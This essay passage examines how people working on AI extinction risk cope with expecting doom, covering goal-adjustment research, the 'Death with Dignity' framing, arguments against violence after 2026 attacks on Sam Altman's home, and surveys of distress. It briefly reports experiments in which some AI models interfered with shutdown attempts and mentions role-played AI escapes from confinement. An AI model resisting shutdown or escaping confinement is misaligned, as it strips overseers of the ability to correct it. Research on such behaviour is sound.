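People who let goals go were a little less distressed but no happier, while those who took up new goals were happier and less distressed. The correlation between taking up new goals and wellbeing was 0.26, which accounts for only about 7% of the differences in wellbeing between people. Most of the studies measured goals and wellbeing at the same time, so they can't show whether new goals make people happier or happy people find new goals more easily. Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality, though the links with wellbeing and distress also held in the experiments and in studies that followed people over time.

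Other results are more mixed. *Individual differences in goal adjustment* (2024) found that people who gave up goals more easily had lower self-esteem and fewer positive feelings. *Regoaling* (2014), about the parents of seriously ill children, notes that new goals help only some people, and that in some cases people who adopted them were more distressed.

People can change goals and keep the same purpose. According to *Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals* (2014), a person may look for another path to the same goal or choose a different goal that serves the same higher one. A doctor who can't cure a disease might work on a test that detects it earlier. Having an alternative also makes it easier to give up a goal. *You have to let go sometimes* (2022) describes an experiment in which optimists abandoned unsolvable anagrams sooner than other people did if they had another task to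 turn to.

This research is about goals that people can't reach, but a 2% chance of survival isn't zero. It also measures only how giving up affects the person who gives up, whereas most of the loss from giving up on AI risk would fall on other people.

### What this predicts for each framing

No experiment has compared the essays' framings, and the people in these studies faced exams, puzzles, noises or illness. Most of the experiments lasted less than an hour, and the long study of students covered only about five years. People who work on AI risk share the danger with everyone else, may work on it for decades and, unlike students who get their marks back, may never find out whether they helped. So the predictions that follow are guesses about how far the findings apply to them.

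Dignity points get their strongest support from the research on new goals. Yudkowsky asks people to stop aiming for survival, which they don't expect, and aim for something closer that serves the same purpose. They would have more control over that result, though a well-run project can still earn nothing. The research on helplessness suggests that a weakness of dignity points is that nobody can see them. Turning the wheel protected rats only if their brains registered that it worked. A researcher would probably also need visible signs of progress, such as a company adopting the test she designed.

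Doing one's best is almost wholly within a person's control, so the research on helplessness supports it as a standard. But Guth reviews a large body of research in which people with specific, difficult goals did better than people told only to do their best, provided they had the ability and were committed to the goal. In her own experiment, such goals also helped defensive pessimists, except when they were given encouragement as well. This supports turning Sabien's standard into definite commitments. It also suggests that a clear target may help an anxious colleague more than encouragement would.

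Playing to outs keeps a person's attention on a possible win, which probably suits some people better than others. Defensive pessimists scored highest at darts when they had first imagined their throws going wrong. Ladish gets out of bed by imagining a wonderful future, and a defensive pessimist who copied him might prepare less. She could still look for outs by asking what would make each one fail. The anagram experiment suggests that optimists have an advantage, because they were quick to leave a hopeless task when they had an alternative. Someone playing to her outs needs to do the same whenever an out proves worthless.

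Mayer's method is the hardest to reconcile with this research. Several theorists whom Riddell and colleagues cite expect people to feel worse if they give up a goal in their minds but keep working towards it, yet Mayer reports feeling better. He may be an exception, or he may have given up only his craving for the result and stayed committed to the work. The usual questionnaires about giving up goals weren't designed to distinguish losing the craving from losing the commitment.

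## Does accepting doom lead to giving up or to reckless acts?

A person who comes to expect extinction can go wrong in three ways. She may become fatalistic, deciding that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. She may gradually stop working on AI risk without ever reaching that conclusion. Or she may become desperate and do something drastic. Guarding against all three at once is hard because advice that calms a desperate person may also encourage a tired one to stop.

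### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers discussed an argument for doing nothing, called the idle argument. In *On Fate*, Cicero gives the example of a sick man. If the man is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, and if he is fated not to recover, he won't either way. One of the two must be his fate, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

Chrysippus believed that fate settles everything, but he rejected this argument because some fated events depend on others. Laius may be fated to have a son, but he can't have one without sleeping with a woman. In the same way, the sick man may be fated both to call a doctor and to recover, but he wouldn't recover without the doctor.

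The idle argument would also excuse almost anything. Someone who thinks AI is nearly certain to be safe could use it to justify cancelling every safety test, and a pedestrian could use it to justify crossing a motorway without looking.

Most people who despair about AI reason from a probability rather than a belief in fate. They say that p(doom) is 90%, so effort is pointless. But that forecast already includes a guess about how hard people will try. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a five in six chance that people will keep working seriously on the problem. She gives humanity a 12% chance of survival if they do and no chance if they stop, so her overall estimate is a 10% chance of survival. If everyone who hears "90% doom" then gives up, the chance falls to zero.

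Another forecaster might also put p(doom) at 90% but think it would be the same whether or not anybody worked on the problem. Only this second forecaster is a fatalist, so you can't identify fatalists by their p(doom) alone.

A more reasonable kind of pessimism is the belief that particular actions change nothing. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay from April 2026, Yudkowsky argues that if the researcher about to make the next advance died, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. He also thinks that shutting down 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of lives, since everyone would still die, only slightly later. These claims about cause and effect could be true or false at any p(doom), so people have to check them for each action.

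Yudkowsky doesn't extend this pessimism to a ban on superintelligence, which he thinks could work if it applied in every country. Some opponents say this would take a worldwide tyranny. He replies that nobody is sure enough of this to conclude that "we should all lie down and die instead". He points out that in the 1940s and 1950s some people thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building nuclear weapons, and they turned out to be wrong. The comparison is encouraging but not close, because everyone had seen what a nuclear bomb does to a city and no company was making huge profits by selling bombs to the public.

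"Death with Dignity" sounds much more fatalistic, at least at the start. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) introduces Yudkowsky's later book by quoting the post's opening claim that humanity won't solve alignment "or even try very hard". A reader who remembers only that line could easily conclude that Yudkowsky was telling people to give up.

### Who stopped working?

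Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he was trying a little less hard. He said he could "afford to be a little kind" to himself because he had already earned a lot of dignity. He had never meant to keep up his earlier pace for ever.

He didn't stop, though, and neither did MIRI. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of technical research, since it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Kraus reviewed. By April 2026 MIRI had also put a draft treaty online. The treaty would confine the specialised chips for training and running large AI models to a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision, according to Yudkowsky's summary in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

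He also describes advising people who were proposing a national ban on new data centres. He told them that a superintelligence in another country could kill them just as easily, and they later added limits on chip exports. He writes that he is still amazed his words may have had any effect. In 2022 he had written that the danger wasn't mainly a matter of getting people to listen.

Psychologists recommend that people whose goal is out of reach give up one route and take up another that serves the same purpose, and MIRI's change of direction looks like that. But the change doesn't show that accepting doom kept anyone working. ChatGPT came out eight months after "Death with Dignity", and politicians became much more willing to talk about AI. Yudkowsky and his colleagues may have kept going because they saw a new opportunity.

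Ladish also kept working. He went on to lead Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In 2025 it published experiments in which some models interfered with attempts to shut them down. This fits what he wrote in 2022, that he knew of no outs but was working on things that outs might require. Evidence that persuades governments could be one of those things.

These people are easy to find because they stayed. They also had salaries, reputations and colleagues to keep them going. Someone who read "Death with Dignity" and left for another line of work probably didn't announce it. If 50 readers quit and 20 others joined the field, the 20 would apply for grants and write about their decision, so the essay might appear to have helped.

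*A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, which Ruby posted less than two weeks after Yudkowsky's essay, reports that some people were deciding to enter the field and that many more posts about AI were appearing on LessWrong. AI laboratories had also published impressive results in the same fortnight, so the essay can't explain all of this. One commenter on the guide, by contrast, told an anxious reader to quit his job, "say bollocks to it all" and enjoy the sunshine. Nobody has counted how many people did this. To find out, someone would have had to survey the same readers before April 2022 and again a year or two later.

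Leaving isn't always a failure, either. Ruby told readers that it was all right if they had nothing to contribute yet. From the outside, someone who spends two years in an ordinary job while learning something useful looks the same as someone who has given up.

### "We're dead anyway"

In "Death with Dignity", a character with a clever scheme argues that his choices matter only in the worlds where it can work, since everyone dies in the others. Yudkowsky replies that even if this could justify betting everything on one improbable assumption, you could do so only once in your life, and people who reason like this usually don't keep count of the improbable assumptions they make.

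Suppose a researcher makes five convenient assumptions, and each has a 20% chance of being true even if the earlier ones are.

| Assumption | Chance that all the assumptions so far are true |
|---|---|
| AI progress will slow down | 20% |
| Today's safety methods will work on far more capable AI | 4% |
| The leading company will use them | 0.8% |
| Its rivals will use them too | 0.16% |
| Governments will stop everyone else | 0.032% |

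The world she is now planning for has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being the real one. If her project would raise the chance of survival by 50 percentage points in that world and do nothing in any other, it adds 0.016 points overall. A duller project that adds 0.1 points in the world she expects is worth about six times as much.

Assumptions can also make one another more likely. If the first one made each of the others 50% likely, the chance that all five are true would be 1.25%, about 40 times as high. She should estimate the chance of the whole set rather than judge each assumption separately.

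Some assumptions are harmless. Anyone who plans a project for next year assumes that AI won't kill everyone this year. If she is wrong, no other plan for next year would have helped. But if she assumes that today's safety methods will work, she stops preparing for the other ways humanity might survive, such as a treaty that prevents anyone from building the AI. Ladish makes a similar distinction in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, warning against "comfortable improbabilities" but approving of work on one necessary part of a plan.

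Yudkowsky also thinks people badly overrate their schemes, because so much goes wrong that nobody foresaw. If a scheme looks certain to work even to him, he gives it perhaps a 50% chance in practice, and if it looks 40% likely to work, he gives it none. He bases these estimates on his experience, not on a record of past schemes. Taken literally, the second estimate would rule out almost every project in the field, including many that he says earn dignity. It makes more sense as a warning to people about to stake everything on one plan.

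### Ethics at the price of failure

Yudkowsky argues that ordinary moral rules still apply to someone who thinks the world is about to end, though that person may feel they don't. He writes, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." He expects every extreme, unethical plan to fail, so anyone who tried one would give up her principles and achieve nothing.

Yudkowsky concludes that a pessimist like him is a "relatively safe" person to be near while the world is ending, though he admits that someone who had no idea what was coming would be safer still. When his imaginary questioner says that some of his fans don't seem so safe, he answers that he failed to teach them whatever he knows. The questioner then asks whether plain speaking might drive fools to desperation. Yudkowsky replies that he had tried not to panic people and it hadn't helped, and that open discussion makes survival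 more likely.

The argument's weakness is that it restrains only people who agree that their plan will fail, and desperate people often don't. Someone who has persuaded himself that one crime would save eight billion lives will think he has found the exception. A person who refuses to kill because killing is wrong doesn't have to settle what the consequences would be first. Yudkowsky comes close to this view when he tells people who calculate badly to rely on their ordinary sense of good and bad behaviour.

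Ladish's essay raised the same worry, since a losing player may abandon caution. Ladish denied that his framing licenses violence, and said that most crazy or violent plans are "really dumb and unlikely to work". One commenter objected that doing enormous damage on purpose is much easier than solving alignment, so an essay could help most of its readers and still do harm overall. For example, if one reckless person sets the field back as far as 200 careful people move it forward, an essay that inspires 199 careful people and one reckless one makes things worse.

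Ladish called the concern legitimate but thought that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. He gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult. The example is only partly reassuring, because although Aum killed far fewer people than it hoped to, its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen and injured thousands.

### Reasons not to hurry

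Rash decisions are usually less dramatic than violence. In a comment on *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, one reader said he had gathered from other LessWrong users that he should quit his job and borrow heavily to rush through an advanced degree in machine learning. He felt he couldn't judge whether they were right. Several people told him he needed neither the loans nor the degree, because funders would pay for a trial period and the field also needed programmers, organisers and policy researchers. Ruby added that the reader should be quite convinced before going into debt, and that a web forum's opinion wasn't enough reason to do it.

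The guide warns against acting rashly or encouraging others to. Ruby notes that even the shortest forecasts were in years, not weeks. If bold new plans were needed, they had already been needed a month earlier, so people could take some time to think.

Forecast timelines have become much shorter since then, but the advice still holds for decisions that take a week or two. Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. A risk of 10% a year is about 0.2% a week, so spending a week checking a plan adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk, and that much only if the plan would have removed the whole danger at once.

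In a July 2022 post about what people should change in response to an "emergency", Anna Salamon advised working at a steady pace. That advice also applies to people who expect failure. People should drop everything and run from a burning building, because the fire will be over in an hour and they can see the exit. AI risk may last for years, and nobody can see a way out, so people still need sleep, savings and time to think.

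Ruby warns about the "unilateralist's curse": when many people can each take the same irreversible step, the one who takes it is likely to be the one who most overestimates its benefits. If 20 people independently consider a harmful plan, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will go ahead. Ruby therefore asks anyone planning political action to discuss it seriously with others who work on AI risk. Other people have probably already thought of the plan, even if nobody has tried it.

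Giving each of the 20 a veto would let one mistaken person block a good plan. Ruby asks for serious discussion rather than unanimous permission, which seems about right for most plans. But nobody should carry out a plan that involves hurting someone, however the discussion goes.

### Threats and violence in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the worry about desperate people was no longer hypothetical. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that callers had told police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. He disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence, and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed him from the group in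 2025.

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set a gate alight but injured nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Prosecutors allege that he had travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman and was carrying a document calling for the killing of AI executives and investors (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The document also discussed "our impending extinction", according to the criminal complaint (Lozano and Oyekanmi, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, 2026).

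He faces federal and local charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026). In July a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August.

Fortune (2026) reports a second attack on Sam Altman's house within three days, this time with gunfire. It also reports that the authorities attributed the first attack to hatred of AI. In mid-April, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported no clear trend of AI-related violence.

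Safety groups condemned the firebombing at once. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". The accused man had joined the public online forums of two protest groups, Stop AI and PauseAI. Stop AI says he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being firmly told it would. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he posted 34 messages on the group's server in about two years, none explicitly calling for violence. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. He held no role in PauseAI and attended none of its events.

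PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make such attacks less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. One of Stop AI's leaders similarly told Goldman that people need something to do other than violence. The idea is plausible, but this case offers only mixed support. Both groups made their rules clear to the man, and he seems to have gone away instead of joining in.

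### What moved the accused man?

Nothing on record connects the attack to "Death with Dignity" or Ladish's reply, but there is a link to the wider argument that AI will cause extinction. Longview Investigations had interviewed the accused man in January for a podcast series about AI. He said he had become worried by the arguments of Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy, which seemed to him to get few good answers. He had first come across people like them in online videos.

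In the interview, he doesn't sound like someone who had accepted doom. He thought that if more people knew what he knew, they would band together and stop AI before it was too late. In December 2025 he had written on PauseAI's server that it was "time to actually act". A convinced fatalist would have had no reason to act. This evidence suggests he felt more urgency than resignation, though his state of mind may have changed a great deal by April.

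Another part of the interview is awkward for Yudkowsky's argument. When the journalist asked whether someone should kill Altman, the man said no, because one person wouldn't make much difference. That is also Yudkowsky's main reason for thinking violence is futile, and if the charges are true, it didn't stop the man for long. According to law enforcement, the document shows that he hoped to inspire others to follow him, so he may have thought his attack would lead to enough others to make a difference.

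### Would violence even help?

Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* within days of the attack, partly to reach impressionable young people who see themselves as humanity's defenders. He says violence would fail even for someone with no moral objection to it. If any one executive or company disappeared, others would buy the same chips and continue the work. An attack also frightens the public and the politicians whose support a treaty would need. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however sure the parent is of the diagnosis.

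A commenter thought this comparison would never persuade a would-be attacker, who believes his target is helping to cause the danger and is not a bystander. A closer comparison would be a man who blows up nuclear power stations because he believes they gave his daughter cancer. Another commenter suggested that an attacker may want to prove how strongly he believes, and the complaint alleges that the accused man wrote that he wanted to show he was sincere.

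Some people who favour faster AI development have taunted pessimists by implying that anyone who really expected extinction would turn to violence. This is the same mistake as assuming that anyone who really believed in doom would be distraught. Yudkowsky answers that people who feared nuclear war after 1945 worked on treaties rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity, because treaties had some chance of dealing with the problem.

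Commenters also disputed Yudkowsky's claim that non-violent movements succeed more often. One had reviewed research on protests and was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. Another objected that academics may not want to publish evidence that violence works, and that successful movements play down their own violence afterwards. Others cited the American Revolution, but Yudkowsky's claim was mainly about states with functioning police, and a lone attacker in San Francisco isn't comparable to an army. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, another forum post, adds that attacks would shift attention from the technical debate to the crime and make AI employees less willing to listen to safety advocates.

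Yudkowsky does support some use of force by governments. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce a ban. He says this differs from private violence because everyone would know the rule in advance and could avoid the strike by obeying it. He would accept the policy even against North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, though he doesn't expect it to use them in retaliation.

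Whether striking a data centre is reckless depends heavily on p(doom). Suppose a strike carries a 1% risk of a war that kills 500 million people, an expected 5 million deaths. If the data centre would otherwise have a 95% chance of killing all eight billion people, the strike is easy to justify. If the chance is 0.01%, which is higher than LeCun's estimate, the data centre's expected toll is 800,000 and the strike is the greater danger. Under a treaty, people with different estimates at least have to argue about this before anyone strikes, while a lone attacker acts on his own estimate.

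### Is the rhetoric to blame?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows the protest groups, told Goldman that nobody should be surprised when constant talk of imminent extinction drives someone to extreme action, even if the speakers never call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating people who campaign for regulation with those who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks ignoring people's concerns can itself cause resentment and, among a few, violence.

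The warnings haven't come only from pessimists. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* notes that Altman, who called for calmer rhetoric after the attack, wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Shielding unstable people from the idea would mean silencing the heads of AI companies as well as their critics.

Weiss-Blatt is probably right that the argument that AI threatens extinction influenced the accused man, since the man said so himself. That doesn't settle what the argument's advocates should have done. If AI really might kill everyone, they have to be able to tell people, and among millions of listeners a few will be seriously ill. Yudkowsky thinks that leaders have a duty to ask their followers not to be violent, but that society shouldn't let "any madman" decide which dangers people may discuss. Advocates can still choose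 to describe the danger in a way that gives frightened listeners something lawful to work for, such as "This will probably kill us unless governments act" rather than "survival is unattainable".

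## Did public despair harm readers?

Very few people who expect extinction turn violent. Critics of "Death with Dignity" complain much more often that it hurt peaceful readers than that it might provoke violence. The post calls survival "unattainable". Yudkowsky had been thinking about superhuman AI for more than twenty years when he wrote it, so readers who would have ignored a stranger's despair had reason to take his seriously.

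Critics say that he and other respected pessimists, by despairing in public, distressed readers, drained people's motivation to work on the problem, and made the whole field look foolish to outsiders. Each charge needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. A student might cry over the post and then apply for a job in AI safety, while a programmer might read it calmly, decide that nothing can be done and never think about it again.

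### Distress

One reader commented that the post had "literally brought me to tears" and asked for guidance on coping with the idea that humanity is doomed. The reader guessed, without data, that 10–40% of AI researchers were badly hurt by facing that idea every day.

Another reader commented on *Another Way to Be Okay* that he resented AI researchers, the culture of LessWrong and, most of all, "certain MIRI founders and their declarations of defeat". He envied his wife, who as far as he knew had never heard any of this, and had decided to leave the forum for good. Duleba wished him well. She guessed that he was hiding his distress from his wife to protect her, and hoped he could talk to someone who already knew about the danger.

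More accounts appeared in December 2025 in response to *turning 20 in the probable pre apocalypse*, a student's essay about growing up as AI advances. One commenter, now 24, was 21 when they read another of Yudkowsky's 2022 essays, on why AI is likely to kill everyone. They then spent nearly a year burned out and often wept at night. Another commenter, aged 21, had been through a depression and warned the student not to learn how to cope from Yudkowsky, describing him as "excellent at what he does" but lacking that skill.

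Other young commenters were upset but didn't mention any essay. A 15-year-old said ChatGPT had come out in their first year of junior high, and wondered whether to prepare for exams that might not matter in five years. Ruby, who is 35, had assumed that people who grew up with rapid change would find it normal, but took the essay as evidence that they don't.

These accounts are believable, but they don't show how much distress the pessimists added. Someone who learned about the danger from Yudkowsky in 2022 might have learned about it in 2023 anyway, when p(doom) became a common term. In that case, his post brought the distress forward by a year. It may also have made the distress worse, since hearing that an expert has given up on survival can be more upsetting than hearing that experts are worried.

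People who are mostly happy can also write sad essays. The student told worried commenters that the essay had come across as more depressed than intended, and that most days were pretty happy.

Scammell and DivineMango first published their collection of advice in April 2022, after Yudkowsky's post prompted a lot of discussion. They warn that conversations about doom can worsen existing mental health conditions, and ask anyone who may be in crisis to see a professional.

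### Motivation

The best evidence that public despair hurt motivation is Ladish's account of a leading alignment researcher who said Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had hurt theirs. But at least two people commented on "Death with Dignity" that it had made them start working on AI risk. One also partly credited a technical report whose proposed solution looked unworkable, and the other had decided not to "leave it to the experts".

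The first of these two, or someone with a very similar history, then described a plan to spend four days thinking about alignment. This person lived in Europe, knew of no alignment organisations there, and expected the work to remain a hobby. An established researcher who works 2,000 hours a year and loses a tenth of them to discouragement loses 200 hours, about six times the newcomer's four days. But a newcomer who stays for a decade could contribute far more than the researcher lost. Counting comments on each side is therefore a poor way to estimate the total effect.

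The same essay can also have both effects on one person. The commenter who spent a year burned out now works on AI safety, finds the work rewarding and is much calmer. A survey would have found serious harm in the first year, but three years later it would have counted the commenter as someone who had joined the field.

Some readers reacted very little. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) describes how one of Yudkowsky's essays frightened its author in 2022. The author found the essay intellectually convincing, but the danger still didn't feel real, and the author did little about it. The danger came to feel real only years later, because of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Readers like this rarely comment at the time, so the comments under a frightening post probably make readers' reactions look stronger than they were.

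### Reputation

A commenter on "Death with Dignity" said their brother refused to consider the risk from AI because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist and the people around him as a cult. The brother's main examples were older than the post and had little to do with despair. One was Yudkowsky's ban on discussing a thought experiment about a vengeful future AI, which only made it famous. The other was Yudkowsky's secrecy about some experiments in which he played an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement. Another commenter replied that without Yudkowsky far fewer people would have heard of the problem, let alone believed in it.

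Near-certain predictions of doom could also damage the credibility of the people who make them. One critic expected that the first AGI might not kill anybody, and that people would then laugh at Yudkowsky and MIRI, even if more dangerous systems were still to come. Someone who had announced that everyone would die would find it harder to get people to listen to later warnings than someone who had put the risk at 20%.

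Gloom can also put off sympathetic readers, which makes the writing less persuasive even when it doesn't upset them. A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's later essays wanted to help but wasn't 99% sure of doom, and felt that following the advice on staying sane as the world ends meant accepting that the end was settled.

### The case for speaking plainly

Yudkowsky anticipated much of this. He argues that open discussion of the danger makes survival more likely, and he says in "Death with Dignity" that there were no plans left for a panic to disrupt.

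He tells readers not to run through the streets wailing, because onlookers would come to associate the belief with people who can't control their emotions, and fewer would then listen if an unexpected chance of survival appeared. He shares his critics' concern about reputation, but thinks the damage would come from hysteria rather than from stating the belief plainly.

Some readers are reassured to hear that many serious experts think AGI is thirty years away. He expects they would be happier and more productive if they kept believing that, and he would rather they didn't give his own view even a small probability out of a sense of duty. This advice is considerate, if backhanded, but it comes at the end of a post full of jokes about which parts are jokes, so a frightened reader could easily take it as sarcasm.

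Bensinger upvoted the post mainly because he wanted people to say candidly what they believed. Another defender argued that the dignity mindset can't do much harm, since people who find it harmful won't use it. That is true of the mindset, which a reader can drop after an hour, but it is much harder to forget that a well-known expert expects everyone to die.

Silence can hurt people too, since readers who are already frightened may be relieved to find that somebody else has noticed the danger. After reading *turning 20 in the probable pre apocalypse*, an 18-year-old student wrote to its author that the essay had shown them they weren't alone. The student had held a rationalist winter solstice gathering for three people in China, and thought it might have been the country's first.

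Even the strongest version of the defence justifies only part of what Yudkowsky published. He had to give his estimate and his reasons to be honest, but he didn't have to call survival "unattainable". That word overstates even his own view, since he goes on to explain how humanity might survive. He also didn't have to announce this on April Fools' Day, under a title that made his personal outlook sound like MIRI's policy. Without these choices, he could have been just as honest and left fewer readers unsure whether to despair.

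### Valentine's criticism

Valentine's "Here's the exit", posted on LessWrong in late 2022, criticises the habit of talking about doom. He doesn't deny that AI is dangerous, but he thinks that many people's terror about it comes from something other than the danger, and that the forum keeps that terror going.

In Valentine's account, the process works like an addiction. A person carries some unbearable pain, such as a sense of inadequacy. Thinking hard about AI distracts her from it and gives her a respectable explanation for feeling terrible. But the thinking never addresses the cause, so the pain returns and she goes back to thinking about AI. She also alarms other people, who alarm her in turn. Valentine thought Yudkowsky had made this "game" more gripping by announcing doom, though probably not on purpose.

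The way out he proposes is to "land on Earth and get sober" by paying attention to bodily sensations, a practice Ruby values. He says that until people have faced the pain directly, they can't tell whether their work on AI is solving the problem or only distracting them, and there is basically no point in their doing it.

Valentine was describing his own experience in 2015 and 2016, which stopped only when he broke down. Several readers recognised it. One, who still thought AI might kill everyone, said the advice would have been tremendously good for them when they were younger. Another described friends who competed to sound the most worried because worry had come to signal intelligence.

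Some of this fits what psychologists say about worry. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, told the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours that people who constantly check upsetting news are often trying to cope in a way that stops them from getting used to the fear. His claim is narrower than Valentine's because it doesn't assume a hidden pain.

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a later post on the same theme, compares talk about AI to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. It guesses that in 2028 life will be much the same and people will still be saying that AGI is imminent. That guess has looked less likely since November 2026, when the AI Futures Project moved its predicted dates earlier, but readers will be able to check it in 2028.

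### What his critics said

Several readers replied that they felt nothing like this and still expected AI to wipe out humanity. One commenter would have welcomed a post that described the pattern in some people and suggested how to tell whether you were one of them. Valentine had instead written that anyone in terror of the end of the world was living in an illusion. Others complained that his argument was impossible to refute, because he could treat any disagreement as a symptom of the addiction.

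Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, liked the advice about the body but rejected the all-or-nothing framing. He expected that people still coming to terms with their emotions had done almost all the good work in history. He also thought that "deal with your trauma first" could take over someone's life as easily as "AI comes first". Valentine answered that he wanted people to heal only the trauma behind this illusion before working on AI.

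A commenter proposed a counterexample to Valentine's rule that a bodily state of emergency is a mistake unless the next few minutes matter. You are locked in a room without water, and the door has a five-digit combination lock. Trying all 100,000 combinations at one a second would take almost 28 hours. No single minute is decisive, but you are right to feel that this is an emergency. Another commenter replied that a pounding heart still wouldn't help you turn the dial.

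The essay, which tells frightened people that they are hallucinating, also upset at least one reader who already agreed with much of it. This person skimmed it, felt awful and helpless, and stopped reading.

Valentine is probably right about some readers and wrong about others, and a person's history may help show which. One commenter had spent their teens and twenties dreading nuclear war and environmental collapse, and eventually traced both fears to a fear of their own death. Someone with that history has more reason to suspect that AI is only the latest subject of an older fear than someone who had never worried about the end of the world before reading the arguments. The origin of the fear doesn't settle how dangerous AI is in either case.

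His account also makes the charge against Yudkowsky harder to judge. If unhappy people are drawn to doom talk, a forum full of it will have many unhappy readers even if the talk harms nobody. But unhappy people may also be the ones most hurt by it.

### How people in the field are doing

In 2026 Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes that effective altruists consider important. Each question received between about 60 and 110 answers, mostly from people aged 25 to 45 with less than ten years in their field. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that few of them seemed to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder. But the median respondent ticked six psychological difficulties from a list, 52% said these at least moderately hurt their productivity, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

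The most common difficulty was switching off from work, followed by imposter syndrome (the fear of not being good enough for one's job), burnout at 59%, guilt at 56% and anxiety at 54%. Fear of death was much less common, at 22%. If the thought of extinction were the main source of distress, we might expect that figure to be higher, though people can dread extinction for the sake of their children or humanity.

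In a discussion of the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter set them beside surveys of PhD students and other early-career academics.

| Difficulty | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had such thoughts frequently |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely |
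| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% had considered leaving because of their mental health |

The academic figures come from several surveys that asked different questions, and the loneliness survey took place during the pandemic, so small differences are not meaningful. The commenter argued that the two groups look alike. Long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers could explain much of the strain in both, and people who work on AI risk may prefer a more flattering explanation.

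Another commenter objected that academia is known for poor pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety has plenty of money, so if people in AI safety are just as unhappy, the subject itself may be the cause. The first commenter replied that many of them live from one short fellowship to the next. By one estimate, AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, while research fellowships were projected to offer at least 2,000 places in 2026. In a follow-up of 18 people five months after they finished one such programme, 17% were unemployed.

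The comparison weakens the case that public despair caused the distress, but doesn't rule it out. *what happens after we bring people into ai safety*, also from 2026, reports a fair amount of burnout at Constellation, a workplace shared by people from many AI safety organisations. Neither its author's impressions nor the survey can separate the effects of a frightening subject from those of an insecure job.

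The survey's sample is another problem. People who were struggling may have been more likely to respond. If they were twice as likely as everyone else, a true rate of 29% would show up as 45%. On the other hand, the survey missed anyone who had already left the field because of despair. The sample also mixes people who work on AI with people who work on factory farming, and it includes nobody who only reads about AI risk, as the man who left LessWrong apparently did.

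Stress and motivation may also have the same source. Another commenter pointed out that people change careers and work hard on AI safety because they think the stakes are enormous, and that the same belief makes them anxious. An essay that strengthened this belief could therefore increase both.

### Experiments on gloomy climate messages

Researchers have tested frightening messages about climate change, but nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tried eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One presented the facts about climate change in a deliberately "doom and gloom" style. The researchers then measured people's beliefs, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. They also measured people's willingness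 to check pages of numbers for a particular pattern, a dull task in which each completed page paid for a tree.

The gloomy message raised people's willingness to share information by about 12%, more than any other intervention. But none of the eleven interventions got people to plant more trees, and several led them to plant fewer. Planting trees required patiently checking numbers, which took more effort than the single click needed to share. If AI is similar, despair might spread quickly through a forum without producing any more alignment research. The number of posts, shares or upvotes would then be a poor measure of whether "Death with Dignity" helped.

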